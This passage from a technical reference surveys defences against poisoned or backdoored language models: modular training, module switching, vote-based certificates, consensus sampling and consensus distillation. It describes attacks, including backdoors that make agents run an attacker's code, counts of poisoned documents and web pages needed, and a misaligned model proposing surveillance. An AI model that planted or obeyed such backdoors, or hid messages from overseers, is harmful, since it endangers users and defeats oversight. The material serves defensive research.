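3. The owners share their experts and router vectors, but not their text.
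4. The builder places all the experts in one model. For each token in each layer, the router compares the token's internal representation with the router vectors and runs the four experts that match best.

The experts can work together without joint training because each was trained alongside the same frozen public expert. The full model has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. Shi and colleagues assembled the seven datasets themselves to stand in for private collections.

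The table gives average benchmark scores. Only the smaller version, with public text, mathematics, educational text and code, was compared with mixtures trained on all the data together.

| System | Four datasets, 24 tasks | Eight datasets, 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best model trained on one private dataset (mathematics) | 42.5 | 41.8 |
| Weighted average of separate models' output probabilities | 43.4 | 47.6 |
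| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Unrestricted mixture, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | – |
| Unrestricted mixture, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 | – |

Keeping the datasets apart therefore lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with a mixture trained on the same data, but that mixture used twice the compute. At equal compute, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher. The paper's abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, whereas the average scores in the table imply 30% with four datasets and 24% with eight.

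FlexOlmo also scored about 10% higher than the averaged outputs of separate models. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the router's ability to combine different experts at different layers. Because the experts are combined this way, they don't produce complete, independent answers that could be put to a vote.

### Withdrawing from FlexOlmo

The builder withdraws an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and router vector. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Removing an expert could harm the model much more if no other data can substitute for that owner's. On mathematics, the full model scores 48.5, the public model scores 8.2, and the models trained on private datasets other than the mathematics one score at most 13.6.

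Without router tuning, removing an owner's module leaves the same weights as if the owner had never taken part. In the version with the best scores, however, the builder tunes all the router vectors together on public documents that a classifier selected for their similarity to each private dataset. After a withdrawal, the remaining vectors have therefore still learned from documents chosen for their similarity to the withdrawn data. To remove that trace, the builder would have to repeat the tuning, which used 5 billion tokens, or use the untuned version, which scores about one point less.

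Removing an expert also does not remove what the model learned from text in the public set. The seven experts account for only about a quarter of the training tokens. A classifier separated news from the rest of the web crawl, so any article it missed stayed in the public model's data. Withdrawing an expert does not delete copies that other people have already downloaded, either.

Sharing weights instead of text reduces leakage but does not prevent it. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and sampled ten 256-token continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo, 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematics data, and 0.1% for the public model. The public model was not trained on these documents, so a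 few of the matches were text that any model might predict. Rates for the other datasets are probably lower, because the mathematics set was the smallest and the expert trained on it three times. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive text train their experts with differential privacy.

### Successors in 2026

In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed FlexOlmo's experts. They subtracted the public expert's weights from those of each of the six available specialist experts and kept a low-rank approximation of the difference, which has the same form as a LoRA adapter. The model shrank from 33.3 billion parameters to 10.8 billion, and its average benchmark score with four active experts rose from 45.5 to 47.2. They chose each adapter's size using some of the benchmarks in that average, so part of the gain may come from the selection.

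Their tests also cast doubt on the benefit of combining so many experts. On the same general benchmarks, the public expert paired with only the mathematics expert scored 47.8, higher than FlexOlmo with all its available experts. Running all seven experts on every token lowered FlexOlmo's score to 41.3. These benchmarks exclude specialist tests such as coding or news writing, where the other experts should help most.

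*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. FlexOlmo's frozen shared layers were an obstacle. With these layers frozen, an expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its benchmark, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. It scored 46.4 when the layers that read and write tokens could also change. BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) therefore allows some shared layers to change while each expert trains, averages the altered versions, and trains a router on a 5% sample of the fine-tuning data from every domain.

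BAR, with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, scored 49.1 on average. An undivided model scored 47.8 when the researchers repeated only the final stages of training, and 50.5 when they also repeated the intermediate stage of training on large domain collections. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the coding score by 16.5 points and changed the other scores by less than two points.

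The averaged layers make deletion harder than in FlexOlmo. If the builder drops the code expert, its data still influences the shared layers and the router. To remove that influence, the builder would have to recompute the average without that expert and retrain the router. Morrison and colleagues tested adding and upgrading experts, but not withdrawing an expert's data.

Their results also suggest that useful behavior is as easy to remove as unwanted data. BAR's safety score rose from 74.9 to 94.0 when the safety expert was added, so anyone with the weights could probably undo most of that gain by deleting that expert.

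### Why removable modules do not stop poisoning

Removing a bad module helps only after someone has discovered that it is bad. Until then, it directly affects the output. In FlexOlmo, each layer adds up the outputs of the active experts, weighted by shares that the router computes from their scores. Four experts with equal scores each get 25%. If a trigger raises one expert's score by 5, its share becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%. Each owner trains both an expert and its router vector, so a malicious owner could try to produce this effect. In a vote among eight models, seven could overrule a bad one, but here the other active experts would contribute almost nothing. This argument follows from the routing formula, since the FlexOlmo experiments measured accuracy and leakage and did not test attacks by a dishonest owner.

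Averaging weights does not limit a malicious contributor's influence either. Averaging ten models reduces each one's change to a tenth, but an attacker can make their change ten times as large.

Merging weakens some backdoors whose makers did not plan for it. In 2024, Arora and colleagues proposed weight averaging as a defense for people who download models from sources they cannot check. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging usually needs three to six models to work well. It proposes instead building a model by taking each block of weights whole from one of the source models. A backdoor is a learned shortcut that may pass through several blocks. Two separately poisoned models rarely have it in the same place, so mixing their blocks should break it.

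A search program looks for a pattern in which neighboring blocks come from different models. The search took 2.6 hours for two models, and the defender can reuse the pattern for any models with the same architecture. The defender then builds the possible combinations and uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose the one that looks least like a backdoored model.

The table shows how often backdoor triggers still worked after Li and colleagues combined two film-review classifiers. Where both classifiers had backdoors, the figure is the average for the two triggers.

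| Models combined | Averaged weights | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| One clean, one with a rare-word trigger | 39.3% | 12.2% |
| Rare-word trigger and inserted-sentence trigger | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Rare-word trigger and sentence-structure trigger | 46.4% | 34.1% |
| Rare-word trigger and synonym trigger | 62.2% | 40.4% |

Before merging, the triggers worked at least 96% of the time. Both methods kept accuracy on ordinary reviews at about 96%. The improvement is large, but a trigger that works 40% of the time is still useful to an attacker. An attacker who knows the switching pattern can also train the backdoor into the blocks that the defender will keep. Li and colleagues respond by searching for a different pattern, which helps only if the attacker cannot predict it.

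Neither method gives a certificate. The module-switching paper proves that, for networks with two linear layers, the outputs of switched models are on average at least as far from the backdoored models' outputs as an averaged model's outputs are. Distance from a backdoored model does not guarantee the right answer, and the theorem does not limit how often a trigger can succeed. The experiments covered only classifiers, not models that generate text.

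## Poisoned language models and certificates for text, 2025 to 2026

A vote can limit the influence of a poisoned shard model, which a router or an average of weights cannot do. How well this protects a language model depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt one shard model. Souly and colleagues found that this number hardly changes as models grow and train on more text. Researchers had previously expressed the amount as a share of the training data, often 0.1%, which implied that an attacker would have to plant more documents to poison a larger model.

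### A near-constant number of documents

The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. Additional models of the two smaller sizes trained on half or twice that amount. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs of each combination gave 72 models, each trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

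Souly and colleagues tested for the backdoor by having each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. No model had a working backdoor after training on 100 poisoned documents.

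In plots from Anthropic's summary of the study, the backdoor began to make the two largest models produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for still larger models or for more harmful behavior.

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched its answers from English to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number needed depends on how the model trains and on the behavior being planted. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) sixteenfold reduced the number from 90 to 20. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that makes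 an agent, a model that acts through software tools, issue a hidden command. This backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however many clean ones there were.

An attacker on the open web has to plant far more documents than the model will be trained on, because most never reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts the chance that a planted text is included at about 0.13%. Allowing for lower rates as well, it estimates that an attacker would need 100,000 to 1 million web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set.

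### Backdoors that survive later training

A raw model goes through more training before anyone uses it, and this training can remove a backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 examples of correct behavior cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But those examples directly targeted the planted behavior, and a builder who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to include them.

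In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, researchers pretrained models on web text that included poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. This took three stages: fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning (training a model to favor the better of two responses) and reinforcement learning. The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the agent run an attacker's code on the user's machine. One trigger was text that can occur naturally in the user's file paths, and the other was a rare string that an attacker must place in the agent's input.

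The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command after all the later training. A dash means the researchers did not run that combination.

| Model parameters | Training text | Poisoned documents | Natural trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
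| 0.6 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | – | 0.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | – | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | – | 0.6% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | – | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0% | – |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

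Clean training did not remove the strongest backdoor. The largest model's rate with the natural trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of later training and 92.7% after the last. It produced the command 50.9% of the time on a single attempt.

With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rate was 20.8% in a model trained on 40 billion tokens but 0.8% in a larger one trained on 100 billion. This also complicates the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. The share of poisoned text may matter for backdoors that have to survive later training. The evidence is limited, because every row below the first three comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model with 500,000 documents and the rare trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

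### What the count implies for 20 shards

The following estimate is this reference's own calculation, not a published result. Suppose a builder divides the pretraining text into 20 shards, trains a model on each, and chooses every token by majority vote. The certificate from Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) allows at most about 10 changed documents, because it assumes that one document can control a model.

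An attacker needs 11 of the 20 models for an outright majority. If poisoning each model takes 250 documents, an attacker who can choose which shards the documents enter needs 11 × 250 = 2,750. An attacker who cannot choose has to spread them over all 20 shards. With 5,000 documents, each shard gets 250 on average, give or take about 15, so roughly half of the shards reach 250. Dividing the data would therefore raise the number of poisoned documents needed from 250 to between 2,750 and about 5,000. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to poison between 2.1 million and 3.8 million web pages, up from about 190,000. A hostile supplier that delivers data in bulk could still easily exceed these numbers.

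The most important assumption is that poisoning still takes 250 documents when a model trains on a twentieth of the data. The evidence for this is strongest if the builder also shrinks the models. A twentieth of 260 billion tokens is 13 billion, which suits a 650-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. That is close to the smallest model Souly and colleagues tested, which needed more than 100 documents. They did not test a 13-billion-parameter model on so little text, and at a fixed model size they varied the amount of text only fourfold. The formula they fitted to the GPT-3.5 results gives some support, since it predicts that cutting a fine-tuning set from 100,000 examples to 5,000 lowers the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 8%.

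If an attack's success depended only on the fraction of data that is poisoned, splitting the data at random would not provide this benefit, because every shard would have the same poisoned fraction as the full dataset.

Several other assumptions affect the result:

- The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. If it is just above 100, an attacker who can choose the shards needs only about 1,100.
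- The clean models have to agree. If they split their votes among several continuations, fewer than 11 poisoned models can win.
- The poisoned models have to agree too. Models that produce random gibberish would scatter their votes, and nine clean models that chose the same token would outvote them. The estimate therefore fits a backdoor with a fixed output better than the one Souly and colleagues mainly studied.
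- The backdoor has to survive later training, and any later training on undivided data has to be clean.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning in a proof for image classifiers. They calculate how many changed labels it takes to switch each shard model's vote, then find the fewest changed labels that could switch enough votes to change the result. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels that ten shards withstood was up to 26.5% higher than for 1,000 shards under DPA's assumption that one label can switch a model. The proof does not make the estimate for language models a guarantee. It covers only changed labels, and its main results are for idealized networks of infinite width.

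### Why certificates for labels fail on text

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that certifying each token of generated text separately is not enough, because each token affects the ones after it.

Suppose an assistant writes "Transfer 250 dollars to Ann", and the vote for "250" would withstand nine poisoned records. That guarantee holds only if the preceding text stays the same. If two poisoned records can change "Transfer" to "Send", the shard models vote on the next token after a different text, and the guarantee for "250" no longer applies. An amount can also span several tokens, in which case no single vote decides it. Treating the whole answer as one label does not help much either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and the shard models would rarely write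 the same one.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees, stability, which means that an attacker cannot change any token of the output, and validity, which means that an attacker cannot make the system produce a particular harmful output. Changing "Transfer" to "Send" breaks stability but does no harm, while changing the recipient could be costly. They define the radius as the smallest number of changes that could make an attack succeed, so the system withstands any smaller number.

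### How many votes an attacker has to move

DPA's certificate already covers the stability of a single token. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many votes an attacker would have to move to make a chosen token win. The attacker moves the fewest votes by always taking the next one from whichever rival is then in the lead and giving it to the target.

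Suppose 20 shard models vote on the first word of the answer to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets nine votes, "I" gets seven, "Unfortunately" gets four, and "Sure", the word the attacker wants, gets none.

| Votes moved | Sorry | I | Unfortunately | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

After five moves, "Sure" has five votes and one of its rivals has six, so the attacker needs a sixth move. Changing the answer from "Sorry" to "I" takes only two moves, or one if "I" wins ties. The stability certificate is therefore weak in this case, even though both words probably begin a refusal.

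In general, if the target starts with n_t votes and each rival c has n_c, the radius is the smallest m for which

Σ max(0, n_c − (n_t + m − 1)) ≤ m,

where the sum runs over the rivals and a tie is not enough to win. The left side counts the votes that the attacker must take away to bring every rival below the target. For m = 5 it is 5 + 3 + 0 = 8, which is too many, and for m = 6 it is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6.

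Validity still requires some agreement among the models. If all 20 choose the same harmless token, the attacker needs 11 votes for the target token to win. If they choose 20 different tokens, two votes are enough.

### From tokens to phrases and conversations

To certify a longer passage, the shard models vote on one token at a time, and each winner is added to the text before the next vote. If no attack within the budget can change the first token, the second vote follows the same text as it would without an attack, so its certificate also holds. The same argument applies to each later token. The passage is therefore stable against any attack smaller than the smallest radius among its tokens. The proof requires each model's vote to be determined by its training data, so a system that samples tokens at random has to use fixed random numbers.

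For validity, the builder specifies a harmful phrase and checks, at each position, how many changes would make the phrase's next token win if its earlier tokens were already in place. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest radius across positions, which is more cautious than necessary. An attacker has to win every vote to produce the whole phrase, so the largest radius is also a valid bound. The certificate covers only the specified phrase, so the same harmful advice in other words needs its own certificate.

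Voting on every token is slow because all the models have to finish one token before any can start the next. In phrase-level certification, each model writes several tokens alone, and the vote is on whole phrases. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes about a fifth as much computation. Longer phrases require fewer rounds of voting, but the models are less likely to agree on one, which lowers the radius.

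The last kind of certificate covers several answers together, much like the collective certificates for image classifiers. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after a harmful answer, the attack succeeds only if the system repeats that answer. The attacker has to cause both harmful answers with the same poisoned records.

### Choosing tools with 500 shard models

Tool use suits this approach because the possible outputs form a short list. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 example requests, each calling for one of 150 software tools, into 500 shards of 100. They used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on each shard. For each request, they treated every valid tool call other than the system's own choice as harmful.

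| System | Accuracy | Median radius | Time per response on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, LoRA in all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 models, LoRA in the last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

A radius of 249 equals 0.5% of the training examples and is almost the highest possible with 500 models, so nearly all the models chose the same tool for half of the test requests. The system still picked the wrong tool for a third of the requests. The shared base model probably explains much of the agreement, since each shard has fewer examples than there are tools.

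Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so the larger burden is using them. The 150 seconds come from running them one after another, at 0.3 seconds each. Enough processors in parallel would cut the delay to 0.3 seconds, but the amount of computation would stay the same. Training only the last three layers saves time because the models can share the computation in the layers below, but it lowers accuracy and the radius.

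The experiment does not show how much dividing the data reduced accuracy, because Ghitu and Wicker compared the 500 models only with the base model and did not also fine-tune one model on all 50,000 examples. The 27-point gain over the base model could be most of what fine-tuning can achieve on this task, or only a small part of it.

### Preference tuning with 20 shards

The guarantees were much weaker for open-ended text. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public Anthropic preference dataset into 20 shards and used it to tune three language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the smallest, OLMo 1B. Percentages are shares of test prompts, and the other figures are average token counts. The run-off election adds a second round between the top two tokens. For validity, the harmful answer was the less safe of the dataset's two responses to each prompt.

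| Guarantee | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same, plain vote | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| First token stays the same, run-off | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Length of unchanged opening, plain vote | 6.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Length of unchanged opening, run-off | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
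| First token of harmful answer blocked | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| Length before harmful answer is possible | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |

Even against a single changed record, the stability guarantee covers about eight tokens at best, which is less than a typical sentence. Validity lasts longer, though this may be partly because the validity tests used less random sampling, which tends to make models agree more. The other two models did worse against nine changed records. With a plain vote, the first token was stable for 9.6% of prompts with Gemma 2 2B and 22.5% with Qwen 1.5 4B.

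The paper also reports that more than 90% of harmful first tokens remain blocked after nine changes. That figure comes from the collective certificates, calculated over batches of 100 prompts, and is hard to reconcile with the separate certificates. For Gemma 2 2B, the separate certificates guarantee 65.6% of prompts against seven changes. If those certificates are tight, as the paper says, seven changes are enough to force the harmful token on the other 34%. An attacker who corrupted nine randomly chosen shards out of 20 should then succeed on at least half of these, or 17% of all prompts, because almost any nine shards include enough of the leading tokens' votes. The collective certificate allows at most 4.5%. Either the separate certificates are much looser than the paper says or the collective ones overstate the protection, so the separate figures are safer to rely on.

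A large radius can also be a sign of generic answers. When Ghitu and Wicker certified five-token phrases, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones. They found that the models tended to fall back on stock refusals such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that information", especially when each shard had little data.

They conclude from their certificates that ordinary fine-tuning is much more secure than preference tuning. But they compare 500 models choosing from 150 tools with 20 models writing free text, so the difference may have little to do with the training method.

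### A test against an actual attack

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the 20-shard systems against a known attack that poisons 10% of the preference data, far more than any of the certificates cover. The backdoor made a model bring up immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla when a trigger phrase appeared. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the topic came up than with a model trained on clean data.

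Here they did train a single model on the full dataset for comparison. Across three language models, four topics and two sampling settings, the vote reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 cases. The attack worked best on the single OLMo 1B model with Tesla as the topic, where the vote cut the success rate from 48.9% to 5.73%. Some attacks were weak even without the vote. With Gemma 2 2B and immigration, for example, the success rate fell from 1.33% to 0.29%.

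The test cannot show how much of this protection came from the vote. To keep total training equal, Ghitu and Wicker gave the undivided model 5,000 training steps and each shard model only 250. A model that trains for a twentieth as long may learn less of everything, including the backdoor. Testing the attack on individual shard models would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports results only for the vote. It also does not compare answer quality, so it remains possible that the 20 models resisted the attack partly because preference tuning had changed them less.

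All these certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning or preference tuning. If the shared base model already had a backdoor, a radius of 249 would count only the additional fine-tuning examples needed to change an already poisoned answer.

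## Learning and sampling only what several models agree on, 2025 to 2026

A certificate based on the number of poisoned records does not help when a supplier corrupts everything it delivers, or when a model goes wrong for reasons nobody has traced to its data. In 2025, researchers began to base guarantees on the number of bad models instead. They asked what a group of models can safely produce together when some of them may be unsafe and nobody knows which.

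An earlier form of the idea comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act as a human demonstrator would. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator. It scores each possible action by the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns to it. When the candidates disagree, the scores add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. It asks less often over time, and events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting stay unlikely with the imitator acting. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator asked for help in about 487 of 32,768 steps and lost no clients. The proofs assume that one of the candidates is exactly right, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic.

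### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling, the algorithm of Kalai and colleagues, abstains when the models disagree because it has no demonstrator to query. The operator has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and chooses a number of rounds, R.

1. The system picks one of the k models at random and draws a complete answer from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
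3. It divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and returns the answer with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If it does not return the answer, it starts a new round. After R rounds without a result, it abstains.

The algorithm is meant for harms that inspection cannot find. For example, a model can hide a secret message in a picture so that nobody can detect it from the picture alone, and some schemes provably achieve this. But such a model gives its own picture a much higher probability than ordinary models do, and the algorithm's second step detects the difference.

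The safety theorem covers any set U of unsafe answers. Let p₍ᵢ₎(U) be the i-th lowest of the probabilities that the k models give to U. Then

Pr[the system returns an answer in U] ≤ R · (p₍₁₎(U) + … + p₍ₛ₎(U)) / s.

The risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. This bound holds for every set U at once, so nobody has to define in advance which answers are unsafe.

For the proof, let f(y) be the average of the probabilities that the k models give to an answer y, and let g(y) be the average of the s lowest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and then returns it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). This is at most the average probability that any s models give to y, including the s safest. Summing over the unsafe answers in U shows that a single round returns an unsafe answer with probability at most the average risk of the s safest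 models. Over R rounds, the probability is at most R times that.

Suppose three models each write a short program. Programs A, B and C are sound, while V contains a hidden vulnerability that the third model is built to plant. The operator sets s to 2.

| Program | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Drawn in a round | Accepted if drawn | Returned by a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.175 |
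| B | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.750 | 0.100 |
| V | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.301 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The system draws V in 30% of rounds but accepts it only about once in 300 draws. Over four rounds, it returns V with probability 0.2%, within the theorem's limit of 0.4%. A system that picked one of the models at random each time would return V 30% of the time.

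The theorem also limits how much information the unsafe models can leak. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm is equivalent to drawing R answers from the safe models alone and letting the unsafe models pick one of them or none. With R + 1 options, this choice can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds (R = 4). The limit applies to each query, so an attacker can collect more over many queries.

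The guarantee limits risk only to a multiple of the safe models' risk, so it is useful only for harms that those models almost never cause. In a November 2025 talk on his work with colleagues, Adam Kalai said that today's models might have a 5% chance of giving in to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. Ten times that risk is 50%, so the guarantee would offer no protection. The same jailbreak also often works on many models. By contrast, a well-behaved model should hide a secret message or plant a vulnerability so rarely that ten times the risk would still be negligible.

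### Overlap and abstention

Each round returns an answer with probability Z, the sum of g(y) over all answers, so the system abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the example, Z is 0.45, so the system abstains 55% of the time after one round and 9% after four.

Z depends partly on the unsafe models, which can lower it by giving little probability to good answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a safe majority limits the damage. If s is more than half of k, the system abstains with probability at most

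(1 − Δ/s)^R,

where Δ is the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 of the safe models. With three models, two of them safe, Δ is the overlap of the safe pair. It is 0.8 in the example, which limits abstention after four rounds to 13% whatever the third model does. Without a safe majority the risk bound still holds, but the unsafe models can force the system to abstain. With s = 1, a rule much like CP-Δ, one model can do this alone by giving zero probability to everything the others would write.

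No other rule does better on both counts. Any rule with the same worst-case risk bound for these models abstains at least as often.

The main experiment used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its pictures. The third source's 150 pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all of them. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned any of them. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

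This was close to the easiest possible case, and Kalai and colleagues call it a sanity check. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third source gave all its probability to its own picture, so the system almost never accepted that picture. Z is therefore one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, similar to those in the experiment. The test confirms the arithmetic on real images but provides no evidence about overlap between different models. Observing no failures in thirty prompts is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%.

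Low overlap is the main obstacle for text. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding by Vyas and colleagues that even models trained in the same way can overlap very little on long outputs. Suppose that at every position the sum of √(q₁q₂) over the vocabulary is 0.97, where 1 would mean that the two models' distributions are identical. Over 200 tokens, the sum for complete texts is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.002, which is an upper limit on the overlap. If a third model gave no probability to anything the two safe models might write, the system would need more than 600 rounds for an even chance of returning an answer, and the risk could then be 600 times that of the safe models.

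The decline need not be this steep. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, so two models that punctuate differently may agree once the text has established one style. Models also overlap much more on short answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no or a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models toward a common distribution, perhaps that of a small model too weak to hide anything, with larger models supplying hints. Another option is to multiply the acceptance ratio by 2^L, capped at 1, which makes abstention much rarer but also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L.

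### Always giving an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for failing when unsafe models collude to give safe answers very low probabilities. It proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s answers with the highest acceptance ratios and returns the one with the largest sum of the k − s highest probabilities the models give it. At this final step, low probabilities from colluding models no longer count against a safe answer.

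The paper proves that the risk is at most

R · μ + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the probability that the shortlist yields an unsafe answer. It treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is the probability that the original algorithm would have abstained. The term is negligible only if abstention was already rare, and nothing in the proof limits ρ when it was not.

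In the example with three models and two rounds, both rounds fail 30% of the time, and every rejected program goes on the shortlist. V wins whenever it is on the shortlist, because the third model gives it a probability of 0.9 and no model gives any other program more than 0.5. The system returns V about 24% of the time, compared with 0.15% under the original algorithm.

The paper's experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the output distributions of real models. The "safe rate" is the share of all runs in which the final answer came from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. The table separates abstentions from answers by unsafe models.

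| Unsafe models | Algorithm | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| A minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Colluding | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new algorithm gave users many more answers, and a larger share of them came from safe models, but users also received about twice as many answers from unsafe models. It is therefore the better choice only where getting no answer is nearly as bad as getting a harmful one. In an extension, when an answer turns out to be unsafe, the system excludes from similar tasks the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In the simulations, about 90% of the excluded models were unsafe.

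### Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment

Consensus sampling starts with existing models and runs all of them for every answer. Narang and colleagues use agreement earlier, to train a single model on data from several suppliers. They are concerned with side effects of fine-tuning data that nobody can detect by reading the data, and two known examples motivate their work.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior caused by training on a narrow kind of bad data. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated prompts. Narang and colleagues saw the same in a model fine-tuned partly on harmful medical advice. When they asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed constant surveillance and a ban on religion and independent thought.

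In the best-known example of subliminal learning, from *Subliminal Learning*, a teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those sequences comes to prefer owls too. This happens only when teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations. The instruction that makes the teacher prefer owls has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector, and fine-tuning on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector.

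### Training a student on the consensus

Narang and colleagues call their method Multi-Source Consensus Distillation. It has three stages.

1. The builder fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each supplier's data. These copies are the teachers.
2. For every prompt in the suppliers' data, the teachers together write a new response, one token at a time, under a rule that keeps only what they agree on. The new response replaces the supplier's.
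3. The builder fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the prompts and new responses. Only this student goes into service, so an answer takes no more computation than with any single model.

The method assumes that more suppliers teach the useful behavior than teach any one unwanted behavior.

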